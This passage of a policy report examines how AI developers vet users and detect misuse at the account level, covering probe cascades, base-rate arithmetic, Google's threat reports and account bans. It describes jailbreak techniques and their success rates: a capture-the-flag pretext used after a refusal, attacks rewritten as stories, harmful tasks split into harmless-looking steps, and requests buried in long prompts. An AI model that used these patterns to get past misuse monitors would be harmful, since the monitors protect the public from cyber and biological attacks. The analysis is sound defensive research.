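The $2 that a developer pays for an identity check leaves out what the check costs the person on the other side.

The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to apply for a cyber model, but a check on every Gemini user would also shut them out of ordinary uses such as homework help. Other people have a document that the software does not accept or cannot read. If the check wrongly rejected 2% of honest people, it would reject 20 million of Gemini's users, compared with 20,000 of a million applicants for a cyber model.

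Vetting can exclude people with valid documents because of their nationality. Forrester's reference to permitted countries implies that some countries are not permitted, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Such restrictions can be sensible, because a developer can hardly verify a company in a country whose government runs hacking operations and controls the company register. But a researcher in such a country may find a flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use, and those hospitals also lose out if the researcher cannot use the model.

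Researchers without an institution face a milder version of the same problem. Unlike Fairwind, Daybreak offers them a way to get access, but only to the lower tier. They also pay for the plan and the security key themselves, and may permanently lose the account if they lose every key and recovery code.

#### Anonymity

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, violent partners and governments they fear. If a developer knows each user's legal name, someone with a court order, a dishonest employee or a thief can connect those questions to a person. Some people would stop asking. This is the strongest reason against vetting everyone, and it would remain even if the check were free and always accurate.

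Toh and Jain propose tiers that would still allow anonymous use at the lowest level, but this would protect anonymity only to the extent that the model available there met people's needs. Someone with a difficult medical question would have to choose between using a weaker model and having their name recorded.

If a provider vets only the people who apply for access to dangerous capabilities, only they lose their anonymity. Most security professionals already work under their own names, but a researcher who takes apart a government's spyware may not want that government to learn who did it.

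#### Stolen documents

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a system used by one of its customer-support contractors. They may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of these users had sent in a document to appeal a decision about their age.

The breach happened at the stage where the automated process had failed and a person had to look at a document. Software can delete an image within seconds of a successful check, but an appeal may keep the image in a support queue for days or weeks. Under the assumptions above, vetting every Gemini user would send 50 million cases to human reviewers, while vetting only applicants would send 50,000. The smaller set of documents might attract more capable thieves, though, because it would amount to a list of people with access to dangerous tools.

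Victims can change a stolen password in a minute and replace a passport in a few weeks, but they keep the same face and date of birth. Thieves can also use the stolen images to pass identity checks elsewhere, so every large collection of documents puts other companies' checks at risk.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues proposed a way to avoid much of this damage in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which reveals nothing else about them. The main purpose is to stop one operator from filling an online service with fake accounts run by AI. It would work roughly as follows:

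1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they are a real person who does not already have a credential from that issuer.
2. The issuer puts a cryptographic credential on the person's phone.
3. When an online service asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the credential is valid which does not reveal whose it is.
4. The phone also creates a pseudonym for that service. The same person always gets the same pseudonym there, and a different one everywhere else.

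The design must limit each person to one credential per issuer, so that nobody can collect thousands. It must also prevent anyone from tracing a pseudonym back to the person or linking a person's pseudonyms across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

Parts of this technology are already in use. Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its Wallet app in 2025 to let people prove their age without showing a document. Biometric Update's *Persona, Incode, Veratad join k-ID's OpenAge initiative for reusable age checks* describes the AgeKey, which lets someone prove their age once and reuse the result on other sites. Persona, the company that verifies individuals for OpenAI, has joined the network behind the AgeKey.

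A personhood credential would let the developer of a consumer chatbot limit each person to one account, or a few, without learning anyone's name. The developer also wouldn't have to store identity documents for a billion users, which thieves could steal. The limit would be looser if the developer accepted several issuers, because someone with credentials from ten of them could open ten accounts.

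The credential would do much less to control a dangerous ability. An extortionist is a real person and would get a credential as easily as the hospital's engineer. The credential does not show the holder's job, training or plans. The holder can also lend it, sell it or lose it to a thief, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers would weaken the system.

Anonymity also removes the deterrent of having to give a name. A developer could therefore use a personhood credential for the ordinary version of a model but would still need real names for the restricted version.

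A middle option is a credential that proves only one relevant fact. A hospital could issue its engineers a credential showing that they belong to its security team, and they could use it without giving their names. If something went wrong, the developer would go to the hospital, which could identify the person responsible from its own logs. This protects the engineer's privacy from the developer and keeps someone accountable. But the hospital has to vouch for its staff, just as in Fairwind, and the independent researcher again has nobody to issue the credential.

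### Whether a developer can vet enough people

The third premise was that the developer can vet enough of the people who need the ability. The number of Gemini users matters little, because the developer doesn't need to vet most of them. By the estimates above, a company of Google's size could easily pay to vet a million applicants or 50,000 organisations.

Existing programmes are much smaller than that. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems and 6,000 hospitals, while OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces of all kinds worldwide by September 2026. Vetting may not be the main obstacle, since many of these utilities have nobody with the time or skill to use a cyber model. OpenAI seems to agree, as it is offering training and technical help alongside its $1 billion commitment to subsidised access for organisations with few resources, which it wants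 them to use within six months. The commitment also includes a pilot with the MS-ISAC, which already supports thousands of public-sector organisations in the United States.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what "need" means. If every organisation that needs protection must have the model itself, the programmes reach far too few. If it is enough for a vetted security company to test the water utility's systems and help repair them, a few thousand approvals could protect very many organisations. The second reading is more realistic, but the arrangement works only if somebody pays for the service and the partners accept small customers.

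The premise is weakest for individuals. Organisations are cheaper to vet per person, easier to hold responsible and more likely to become large customers, so a developer has strong reasons to serve them first. OpenAI initially aimed not to decide centrally who may defend themselves, but by November it had closed applications for its strongest cyber tier to anyone without an organisation. That restriction makes it less likely that an independent researcher will find a flaw that every vetted company has missed.

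## Detecting misuse from an account's behaviour

A few threat actors pass vetting, and most chatbot users are never vetted. In both cases the developer has to detect misuse from what people do with the model.

A prompt filter classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless, whereas account-level detection classifies the whole account, so the two can reach different results. The extortionist who builds an exploit from a series of small questions may never send a prompt that a filter should block. A novelist who asks how a character could poison a rival may set off the filter, even though two years of questions about plot and dialogue make the request look harmless.

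Judging behaviour by account is difficult because an account doesn't always correspond to one person. Ten people in a laboratory may share one login, so one student's odd questions count against everyone. If a thief takes over the hospital engineer's account, the engineer's clean record makes the thief look trustworthy. The developer can give more weight to recent behaviour, but that helps an attacker who spreads questions over many months, because the older ones then count for little. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts, which weakens any method that judges each account separately.

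### The six kinds of evidence

The evidence that Shah and colleagues list runs from a single prompt to what the developer knows about the user's background. Each kind can reveal something that the others miss:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | An openly harmful request | An engineer and an extortionist may type the same words |
| The model's first response | Dangerous help, even if the prompt disguised the request | The model has to write the answer before anyone can check it |
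| The conversation so far | A harmful aim that emerges over several turns | The user can start a new conversation |
| The same user's past conversations | Weeks of questions about one flaw or one target | The developer has to keep them |
| Other users' past conversations | Several accounts that attack the same target or share a jailbreak | The developer has to search innocent people's records |
| Background information about the user | Whether a request fits the person's job | The developer knows little about most consumers |

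A system that uses only the prompt, the response and the current conversation can assess that conversation but not the account. Assessing the account requires past conversations, so the developer has to store records. Shah and colleagues accept that a developer may want to use only some of this evidence, because the rest costs money, intrudes on privacy or requires identity checks that annoy users.

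Customers who fine-tune a model also give the developer their training data to inspect. This data is harder to judge than a prompt, because fine-tuning on a dataset that looks harmless can still remove a model's safeguards.

### Four detectors and a cascade

A probe needs the least computation of the four detectors in the 2025 paper. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. The model produces these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, and the developer can easily retrain it or make it stricter. However, it covers only the current conversation. A custom classifier is a separate language model trained to score text for harm. It needs somewhat more computation and takes longer to adjust, but it can learn subtler patterns, and the developer can also train it on earlier conversations.

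The developer can also prompt a general language model to judge the case. The model can use any of the six kinds of evidence, though longer histories add cost and delay. Human reviewers can also use all the evidence, but they are much slower, and the more they read, the more privacy users lose. They may be harder to exploit, however, since researchers have found jailbreaks that work on many language models but nothing comparable for people.

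The detectors that can use an account's history are therefore the least practical to run on everything. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a detector that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a simple version with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

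A developer could extend this to accounts:

1. A probe scores every prompt, and most prompts go no further.
2. A language model reads each doubtful prompt together with the conversation around it.
3. The system adds the result to a running record for the account.
4. If the record looks unusual, a stronger model reads the account's history and compares it with the user's declared purpose, if there is one.
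5. A person reviews the most serious cases.

The first step is the weak point, because the extortionist's small questions look like ordinary debugging. Each may score low and never reach the model that could connect them. The developer then needs some other reason to look at that account.

### Warning signs from banking

Banks look for suspicious customers partly by their patterns of activity, and Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers could do the same. Common signals in finance include:

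- connections from internet addresses in high-risk or sanctioned countries
- more activity than the bank expected from the customer
- abrupt changes in how someone uses the account
- a change in who owns the account

A developer can check these signals without reading any conversations. Suppose the hospital's security team usually sends 50 requests a week, all in working hours, and then sends 5,000 on a Sunday night. An intruder may have taken over the account, or the team may be responding properly to a serious flaw that the makers of the hospital's file-transfer program announced on Saturday. The developer now knows where to look, but someone still has to read the requests or call the hospital.

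Changes of ownership matter most for approved organisations. If a company that tests its clients' networks gets access and is then sold, the buyer inherits that access without having been approved. A developer can catch this by checking company registers from time to time, which takes little work for a few thousand organisations.

Location is less reliable because anyone can hide it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. Shah and colleagues note that the developer may have to prohibit VPNs before it can rely on location. A ban seems reasonable for a restricted cyber model, but it would be a bad rule for a consumer chatbot because people who live under censorship may need a VPN to reach it.

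Volume is also a weaker signal for AI than for banking. A customer who starts using an AI agent can go from ten requests a day to thousands overnight, so a developer that flagged every jump would mostly flag legitimate use of new features.

Banks have also learned that customers adapt to a known threshold. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money over several days or accounts, and lawmakers then made such splitting a crime. A user can similarly divide a dangerous task into small questions. A bank can add up the deposits, but pieces of an exploit have no common unit, so a developer needs a capable model or an expert to judge what they amount to.

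### The base-rate problem

When malicious users are rare, false positives can far outnumber real cases. Suppose that a product has 500 million accounts and that one in a million, or 500 in total, is malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 450 malicious accounts and about 500,000 innocent ones.

A second, independent check then examines the flagged accounts. It catches 80% of the culprits among them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent accounts. That leaves 360 culprits and about 5,000 innocent accounts still flagged.

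The odds calculation used earlier for vetting also applies here. The first check multiplies the odds that a flagged account is malicious by 900 (90% ÷ 0.1%), and the second multiplies them by 80 (80% ÷ 1%). Together they raise the odds 72,000-fold, but about 14 of every 15 accounts flagged by both checks are still innocent.

This result depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If both tend to flag security students as attackers, for example, the second check might wrongly flag half of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged, leaving about 250,000 innocent accounts still under suspicion.

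| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | About 500 million | 0.0001% |
| After the first check | 450 | About 500,000 | 0.09% |
| After an independent second check | 360 | About 5,000 | 6.7% |
| After a second check that shares the first one's errors | 360 | About 250,000 | 0.14% |

If reviewing an account takes an hour and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the independent checks leave enough work for three or four reviewers, while the checks that err together leave enough for more than 150.

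Shah and colleagues recommend combining detectors because their failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but add that research had not quantified the benefit of doing so. Developers are adopting this layered approach, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Two language models trained on similar examples of attacks will probably share many errors. A check on the text and a check on login patterns are less likely to fail together because they use different evidence.

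Each added check also misses some culprits. The second check misses 90, and it can't catch the 50 that the first missed because it never examines them. A third independent check as good as the second would leave only about 50 innocent accounts flagged, but it would also reduce the number of culprits found to 288, so more than 200 of the original 500 would escape. If each of them could cause severe harm, that would be a poor result even with so few innocent people affected.

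#### Why a smaller group is easier to monitor

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. In the earlier Fairwind Program example, 13,000 employees had access and one in 10,000 would abuse it. The first detector alone would flag about 13 innocent employees and probably catch the one or two culprits. Roughly one in 12 flagged accounts would be malicious, compared with about one in 1,100 among the public.

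People with restricted access are individually more dangerous because the model refuses fewer of their requests. But there are few enough of them that a developer could investigate every alert, and it can compare their behaviour with the purpose they declared. These are strong reasons to restrict access even when the developer cannot judge anyone's intentions through vetting.

### Google's probes for Gemini

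Google DeepMind has tested the low-compute end of a cascade in detail. Kramár, Engels, Shah and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose cyberattacks because these closely resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, everyday programming. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public products.

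One difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several large programs, and an attacker can bury one harmful request in all that code. The simplest probe averages its score over the whole text, so the harmful part hardly affects the result, and it missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe the researchers selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed only 3%, although its training included no long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times more expensive.

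The researchers compared their probes with language models that had instructions to spot attacks. These are the results for the selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless text wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
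| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues combined the results into a single error score. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary text ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The selected probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

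A cascade of the two did better than either alone when it sent about 8% of the prompts to Flash, but the margins of error are wide, so the improvement is uncertain. The saving from sending so few prompts to Flash is certain, and it matters more at Google's scale, since checking every prompt with a comparable language model could double the cost of running the product.

The worst results came from disguised attacks, of which the selected probe missed more than two in five. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work each attack into a story and a second model confirm that the answer was still harmful. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt, and suggest combining probes with user-level safeguards.

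#### From flagged prompts to flagged accounts

The study tests prompts and conversations, not accounts, but its error rates show why a developer cannot simply investigate everyone who sets off a probe. Suppose that a programmer sends 1,000 harmless prompts and that each has a separate 0.7% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Nearly every busy programmer would come under suspicion if a single alarm were enough. Counting the alarms works much better. The programmer would set off about seven, while someone who sent 100 attacks disguised as stories would set off about 58, even though the probe missed many of them. The main advantage of judging accounts is that attackers who have to ask repeatedly give the developer repeated chances to notice them.

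Counting alarms does not distinguish attackers from people who work in security. At the study's rate for short security questions, an honest researcher who sent 1,000 of them would set off about 67 alarms, slightly more than the attacker. Refining the calculation would not solve this, because the two accounts contain similar text. The developer would have to know whether the researcher had permission to test the software, which is why registered targets and specific statements of intended use are valuable.

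#### Evidence on longer histories

In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed about three times as many attacks when the harmful aim emerged over several turns. Those conversations were synthetic, and each eventually became openly malicious, which a careful attacker might avoid.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) gives more encouraging results. The researchers split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps, which got past GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A lightweight monitor that reviewed the steps together as they built up stopped 93% of these attacks, and it still worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks.

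This supports the idea that an account's history can reveal misuse that isn't visible in single prompts. But the monitor was given the related steps directly. In a real account, months of recipes, emails and homework may separate one relevant question from the next, and the monitor would first have to find the relevant questions.

### The safeguards around Gemini 4 Argon

Colantuoni's (2026) Italian summary of the post by Dragan and Popa describes three layers that protect the public version of Argon against jailbreaks in real time. The first analyses each request in the context of the conversation. The second uses components inside the system to detect harmful inputs that look innocent. The third follows the model's reasoning as it works and can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous.

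The third layer improves on the probes in the Gemini study, which examined only the user's input. A disguised request may get past a detector that reads the prompt, but the model has to work out what the user really wants before it can help, and its reasoning may then reveal the harmful aim. This assumes that the model reasons openly enough for a monitor to follow.

All three layers operate within a conversation. Google handles accounts separately, after launch. Its update on responsible AI (Google, 2026) describes automated systems and human reviews that look for activity and behaviour suggesting misuse. That wording is broad enough to include account-level detection, but the update gives no error rates.

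Google's safety report on Argon has the same imbalance. Its tests of misuse safeguards take up about eight pages, with no headings that mention accounts, while post-launch monitoring and account enforcement together take up less than a page.

A red team can try thousands of jailbreaks in a week and count how many work. To test account-level detection, it would have to run realistic accounts for months, with ordinary use mixed in, and then see which ones the company noticed. This would not be especially difficult for a company of Google's size, and it would measure the share of patient attackers that the system misses, which is the most important number for a safety case here.

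### What Google has caught

Some evidence comes from real attackers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks state-backed hackers, criminals and propaganda campaigns, has published several reports on how these attackers use Gemini.

The first, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), describes how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries used Gemini. Iranian groups used it the most. Most of the hackers wanted help with research, translation or debugging. Gemini made them more productive but did not give them new abilities. Some tried jailbreaks copied from the internet, but these failed.

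The team already tracks many of these groups through their attacks elsewhere, and it probably relied heavily on this background information to find them. A request to translate a technical manual is not suspicious in itself, but it is worth investigating when it comes from an account that can be connected to a known group. Few AI developers have comparable intelligence, and even Google's is less useful against someone planning a first attack.

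A report from November 2025 describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini for help with exploiting a system. Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which players break into practice systems, and got useful answers. After that, the hacker used the same excuse for many other questions about attacking particular software and email services. Any one of these prompts could have come from a student, but together they are much harder to explain as part of a game.

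In the same report, Iranian hackers who posed as students pasted in a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server controlling their malware. Google used this mistake to disrupt their wider operation. An account's activity can therefore reveal more than the user's intent, and a developer that closed the account at the first suspicious prompt might never learn where the attack was coming from.

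In February 2026 the group reported a different kind of misuse, which was exposed by its volume. A campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning so that someone could train another model to imitate it. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time. The campaign was theft of a commercial product rather than severe harm, and few dangerous projects need nearly as many prompts.

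These reports show that Google can find real threat actors, including skilled ones, and that it sometimes learns enough to act against them outside Gemini. They cannot show how many it missed. The cases Google finds may also be unrepresentative, because a hacker who reuses the same excuse or pastes in a server's address is easier to find than one who does neither. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or both.

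### The cost to privacy

Account-level detection requires the developer to keep records of what people ask, and sometimes to have staff read them. Most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. In the base-rate example, sending every account flagged by the first check to human reviewers would expose the histories of 500,000 innocent users to find 450 culprits. Adding the second, independent check would reduce the number of innocent users exposed to about 5,000. Better automated checks therefore protect privacy as well as saving money, provided that users accept software reading their conversations.

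A developer's retention rules limit how far back it can look at an account's behaviour. In 2025 the Gemini app kept a user's activity for 18 months by default. Users could shorten this period or turn the setting off. If they turned it off, Google kept new conversations for up to 72 hours. For paying users of the Gemini API, Google kept prompts and responses for 55 days to detect abuse.

Fifty-five days of history is enough to investigate a ransomware attack that took a weekend to prepare, but if someone spent six months on a biological weapon, most of their history would be deleted before they finished. A user who turns off the activity setting leaves almost no history. Many people do this for good reasons, so a developer cannot treat that choice alone as a sign of guilt.

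Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps none of their prompts. Security companies have reason to want this, since a thief who stole the records would get a list of unpatched flaws, but they are also among the customers most likely to have access to a less restricted model. The developer can still run a probe on each request as it arrives, then keep the score and delete the prompt. It would still see a rise in alarms, but nobody could go back and read what had caused them. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer could make retention a condition of access, or require the customer to keep the records and produce them during an investigation.

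#### Summaries instead of conversations

In 2024, Anthropic developed Clio, a method for studying how people use its models without staff reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and has a model describe each remaining group for analysts to review.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, but many accounts used similar prompts in a coordinated way. Anthropic found the pattern with much less reading than a manual search would have needed.

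The privacy protection also limits what Clio can find, because discarding small groups means missing a lone attacker with an unusual plan, who may be the most dangerous person on the service. To act on a suspicious group, the company has to trace it back to particular accounts, so the people in that group lose the protection. Clio is better suited to discovering new patterns of abuse than to judging whether one virology student is dangerous.

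### Whether misuse shows up in time

The fourth premise behind vetted access was that misuse by anyone who passes or avoids the check shows up in time. That requires:

time to notice + time to respond < time from dangerous help to severe harm

A developer has more chances to detect misuse when the attacker has to ask more questions. Investigators had many chances to notice the long campaigns in Google's threat reports. They would have fewer with a catastrophic biological attack, which Redwood Research estimates might take only a few hundred queries, and a vetted user's queries may all look like legitimate research. But the attacker would still need months of laboratory work after the last answer, which gives the developer time to review the account and contact the authorities. This time helps only if the records still exist and the developer knows who the user is, which is another reason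 to require a real name for restricted biological help.

The order of difficulty is reversed for cyberattacks. Attackers usually need more help, which creates more evidence, but they can use a working exploit the same afternoon they get it. A human review that takes two days can limit later attacks and help the victims, but it comes too late to prevent the first attack. Only automatic detectors are fast enough to do that, and they have the most trouble with disguised requests.

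The premise is therefore most plausible for users whom the developer has vetted, who have declared their work, and who need the model's help many times. It is least plausible for an anonymous user who asks a few well-disguised questions and acts on the answers at once. For cases in between, its plausibility depends largely on how many patient attackers the account-level checks miss, and Google has published no measurement of that.

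## Banning an account and the alternatives to a ban

A developer's best-known response to misuse is to ban the account, but banning the wrong person does a lot of damage, and a determined misuser can often return under another name.

### What a ban can achieve

A ban stops harm in progress only if the misuser still needs the model. For example, an extortionist who is halfway through writing an exploit to use against a hospital loses the conversation and the model's help with the rest. If the exploit is already finished, closing the account does not protect the hospital.

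A ban also makes the next attempt harder, because the misuser has to get another account. How much harder depends on what the developer requires of new users. If an email address is enough, the ban delays the misuser by only a few minutes.

The threat of a ban can also deter people who have something to lose, such as a vetted network tester whose job depends on the tool.

A developer can also learn from an account before closing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, among others. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It chose the most notable cases for the report, so a developer probably learns less from an ordinary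 ban.

Leaving a suspect's account open lets the developer learn more about them, but it also lets them keep using the model, as in the case of the Iranian hackers who gave away their server's address. Delaying a ban makes sense while a suspect is translating manuals, but it is reckless once they have most of an exploit.

### Milder responses

Shah and colleagues distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. In a hard intervention, the developer blocks the answer, replaces it with a stock reply or ends the chat. In a soft one, the developer adds an instruction to guide the model or has a language model rewrite the answer without the harmful part.

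Blocking suits answers that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as the details of a viral surface protein. It takes effect before the user has learned anything. However, an attacker whose request is blocked can see that the wording failed and try another.

When the detector is unsure, adding an instruction is better than ending the chat. Shah and colleagues argue that a false positive harms the user's experience less when the system inserts text that nudges the model towards refusing than when it ends the chat. For example, if a novelist asks how a character could poison a rival, the model can write the scene without the dose, and the novelist may never notice. This only works if the model follows the instruction, and an attacker with a good jailbreak may already have stopped it from doing so.

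Switching a user to a weaker model lets the developer keep watching what a misuser is trying to do. Shah and colleagues say this works only if the weaker model is not capable of large-scale harm and malicious users do not react to the switch. The first condition gets harder to meet every year as weaker models improve. The second may not hold, because an attacker could detect the switch by asking the same hard question from two accounts and comparing the answers. A quiet switch is also unfair to people flagged by mistake. The hospital's engineer would get worse code without knowing why, and so could not appeal.

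Limiting how much a user can ask helps against misuse that requires many prompts, such as the campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning. It also gives human reviewers time to review the account. It does little against someone who needs only 50 answers and is willing to wait.

Which response is right depends on how sure the developer is. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account is malicious, *H* the harm that a ban would prevent if it is, and *L* the loss to the user if it is not. A ban is worth it when:

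*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

In the earlier example, about one in 15 accounts still flagged after two independent checks was malicious. Banning all of them would make sense only if *H* were more than 14 times *L*. *H* is easily that large when the suspected misuse is building a biological weapon, but probably not when it is spam. Milder responses reduce *L*, so a developer can use them on much weaker evidence.

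### Google's enforcement, and how far a ban reaches

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a short section on account enforcement, but the rules that apply to users are in the terms and policies of each product. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, as it stood in February 2026, lists four steps the company "may" take:

1. It emails the user to understand what they are doing and bring it within the rules.
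2. It temporarily limits their use.
3. It temporarily suspends their access.
4. As a last resort, and for serious violations, it permanently closes their access to the API "and other Google services".

Google promises to provide an appeal link with any suspension or closure. Its staff may manually review a project that consistently looks suspicious. One project can serve thousands of a customer's own users, so suspending it over one of them would cut off all the others. Contacting the customer early could avoid this, since the customer may be able to remove the one person responsible.

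The fourth step leaves open whether someone who misuses Gemini could also lose their email and photos. Many developers feared this in November 2026, after a viral post about a disabled Google account. Google replied that its "standard approach" to people who break the rules of Gemini or of Antigravity, its coding tool, is to warn them and then disable only that service. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that Google rewrote the Antigravity terms on 1 December. Under the old terms, Google could act against users' "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts", which some had read as a threat to their whole Google account. Under the new terms, users can appeal a suspension, and it has "no impact on your broader Google account".

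The firm promise therefore covers only one coding tool. The wider statement describes a standard approach, which allows exceptions, and the API policy makes one for serious violations.

A narrow ban is right for the offences that caused most of the worry. Copes (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* that the new terms still prohibit pooling accounts and connecting an Antigravity login to unapproved software. Neither offence comes close to severe harm, though pooling makes it harder to tell whose behaviour an account's history records.

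For dangerous misuse, a ban on one product can be too narrow. In the Google developer forum post *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user complained that Google had suspended their coding tools while the Gemini web app still worked. This was proportionate for someone who had used third-party software. But if they had been writing exploits for an extortion scheme, they could have continued in the web app. A sensible middle course would be to ban such a user from every product that offers Gemini but let them keep their email.

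Extending the ban to the whole Google account would add deterrence, but mostly for people who are unlikely to be planning an attack from that account, such as someone who would lose 15 years of photos and correspondence. A professional criminal would use an empty account and so have little to lose.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

In the November case, Google disabled a developer's account while the developer was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google called this "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI use, and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abusive accounts. Copes explains that the developer had not used the account for some time and had then activated a gifted trial. The on-screen notice said the account seemed to belong to a group used to break Google's policies, possibly by a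 bot.

A developer that wants its bans to last has to look for much the same things: new activity on an old account, links to other accounts, and signs of automation. These are good clues that a misuser has returned, but they also fit an ordinary person trying out a product. Stricter enforcement against returning misusers will therefore produce more mistakes like this one.

Google restored the account within a day. Sharma points out that its owner had a viral post and direct contact with someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. Some report long waits. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a Google forum user wrote that Google had promised a reply within two business days but had sent none after more than two weeks. Individual complaints like this are hard to check, and they don't show how long a typical appeal takes.

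Some reports of wrongful bans are doubtful. In April 2026 Android Authority (2026) reported on a British family locked out of their accounts, supposedly because of a child's embarrassing exchange with Gemini. According to Android Authority's *Google questions family's X-rated Gemini account-ban story* (2026), Google replied that action against a child's account should not affect other family members, and that it had found no recent bans fitting the description. In an older, better-established case, Google banned many people's entire accounts for "spamming" a YouTube video with emojis, which the video's creator had encouraged them to do. Android Authority reports that Google took days to reactivate the accounts and that some users lost data.

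After the November case, Google expanded text-message verification so that more people could unlock their own accounts. This works well for a suspected hijacking, where Google needs to confirm that the right person is using the account, but it cannot settle an accusation of misuse. An independent security researcher banned for asking about exploits would have to show that the work was legitimate, and someone at Google would have to read the prompts and judge. Google keeps API prompts for 55 days, so a slow appeal could outlast that period unless Google sets the disputed records aside.

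Wrongful bans also make misuse harder to detect. Sharma reports that some developers advised each other to try Gemini from a "burner" account. An honest person who takes this advice has no account history that could show legitimate use, and looks more like a misuser than before.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, which stores information for its users, to give specific reasons when it suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Article 20 requires most online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, to offer a free complaint procedure for at least six months, and bars them from deciding complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets these platforms' users take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions are not binding.

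These rules fit YouTube much better than Gemini. A private conversation with a chatbot does not reach the public, so someone banned from the chatbot may have a right to be told why but not to use the complaint procedure. That would be odd, since losing the chatbot could matter more to a programmer than losing a video channel.

### How much a ban costs a misuser

Suppose that a misuser needs *n* useful answers. The developer catches each harmful request with probability *q*, blocks it and bans the account at once, and the misuser opens another account and continues. For every answer obtained, an average of *q*/(1 − *q*) requests fail, and each failure costs an account:

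expected accounts lost = *nq* ÷ (1 − *q*)

To get 50 answers, the misuser loses 12.5 accounts if *q* is 0.2, 450 if it is 0.9, and 4,950 if it is 0.99. Improving a detector that is already good therefore has a much larger effect than improving a poor one.

What this costs depends on the price of a replacement account in time or money. If each takes ten minutes to set up, 12.5 accounts cost about two hours and 450 cost 75 hours. If the developer could really hold each person to one account, the misuser would have to get all 50 answers before the first ban. With *q* at only 0.2, the chance of that is:

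(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 70,000

A mediocre detector combined with a strict limit on accounts hinders misuse much more than an excellent detector on a service where banned users can sign up again.

Banning at the first alarm would also remove nearly every busy programmer, given the false alarm rates in Google's study of its probes. If the developer bans only at the third caught request, the misuser loses about a third as many accounts (150 instead of 450, or about four instead of 12.5).

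#### The effect of delay

Delaying the ban does more damage, for example if it comes ten requests after the first one the developer catches. The table's figures for late bans are approximate because they are calculated by dividing 50 by the average number of answers each account yields.

| Chance of catching a request (*q*) | Block and ban at once | Block at once, ban ten requests later | No blocking, ban ten requests later |
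|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 accounts | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 450 | 45 | 4.5 |

In the last column, the quality of the detector hardly matters. Each account yields at least ten answers however good the detector is, so the misuser never needs more than five accounts. Such a developer would gain far more from acting faster than from detecting better. If the developer blocks each request it catches while deciding on the ban, an excellent detector keeps much of its value.

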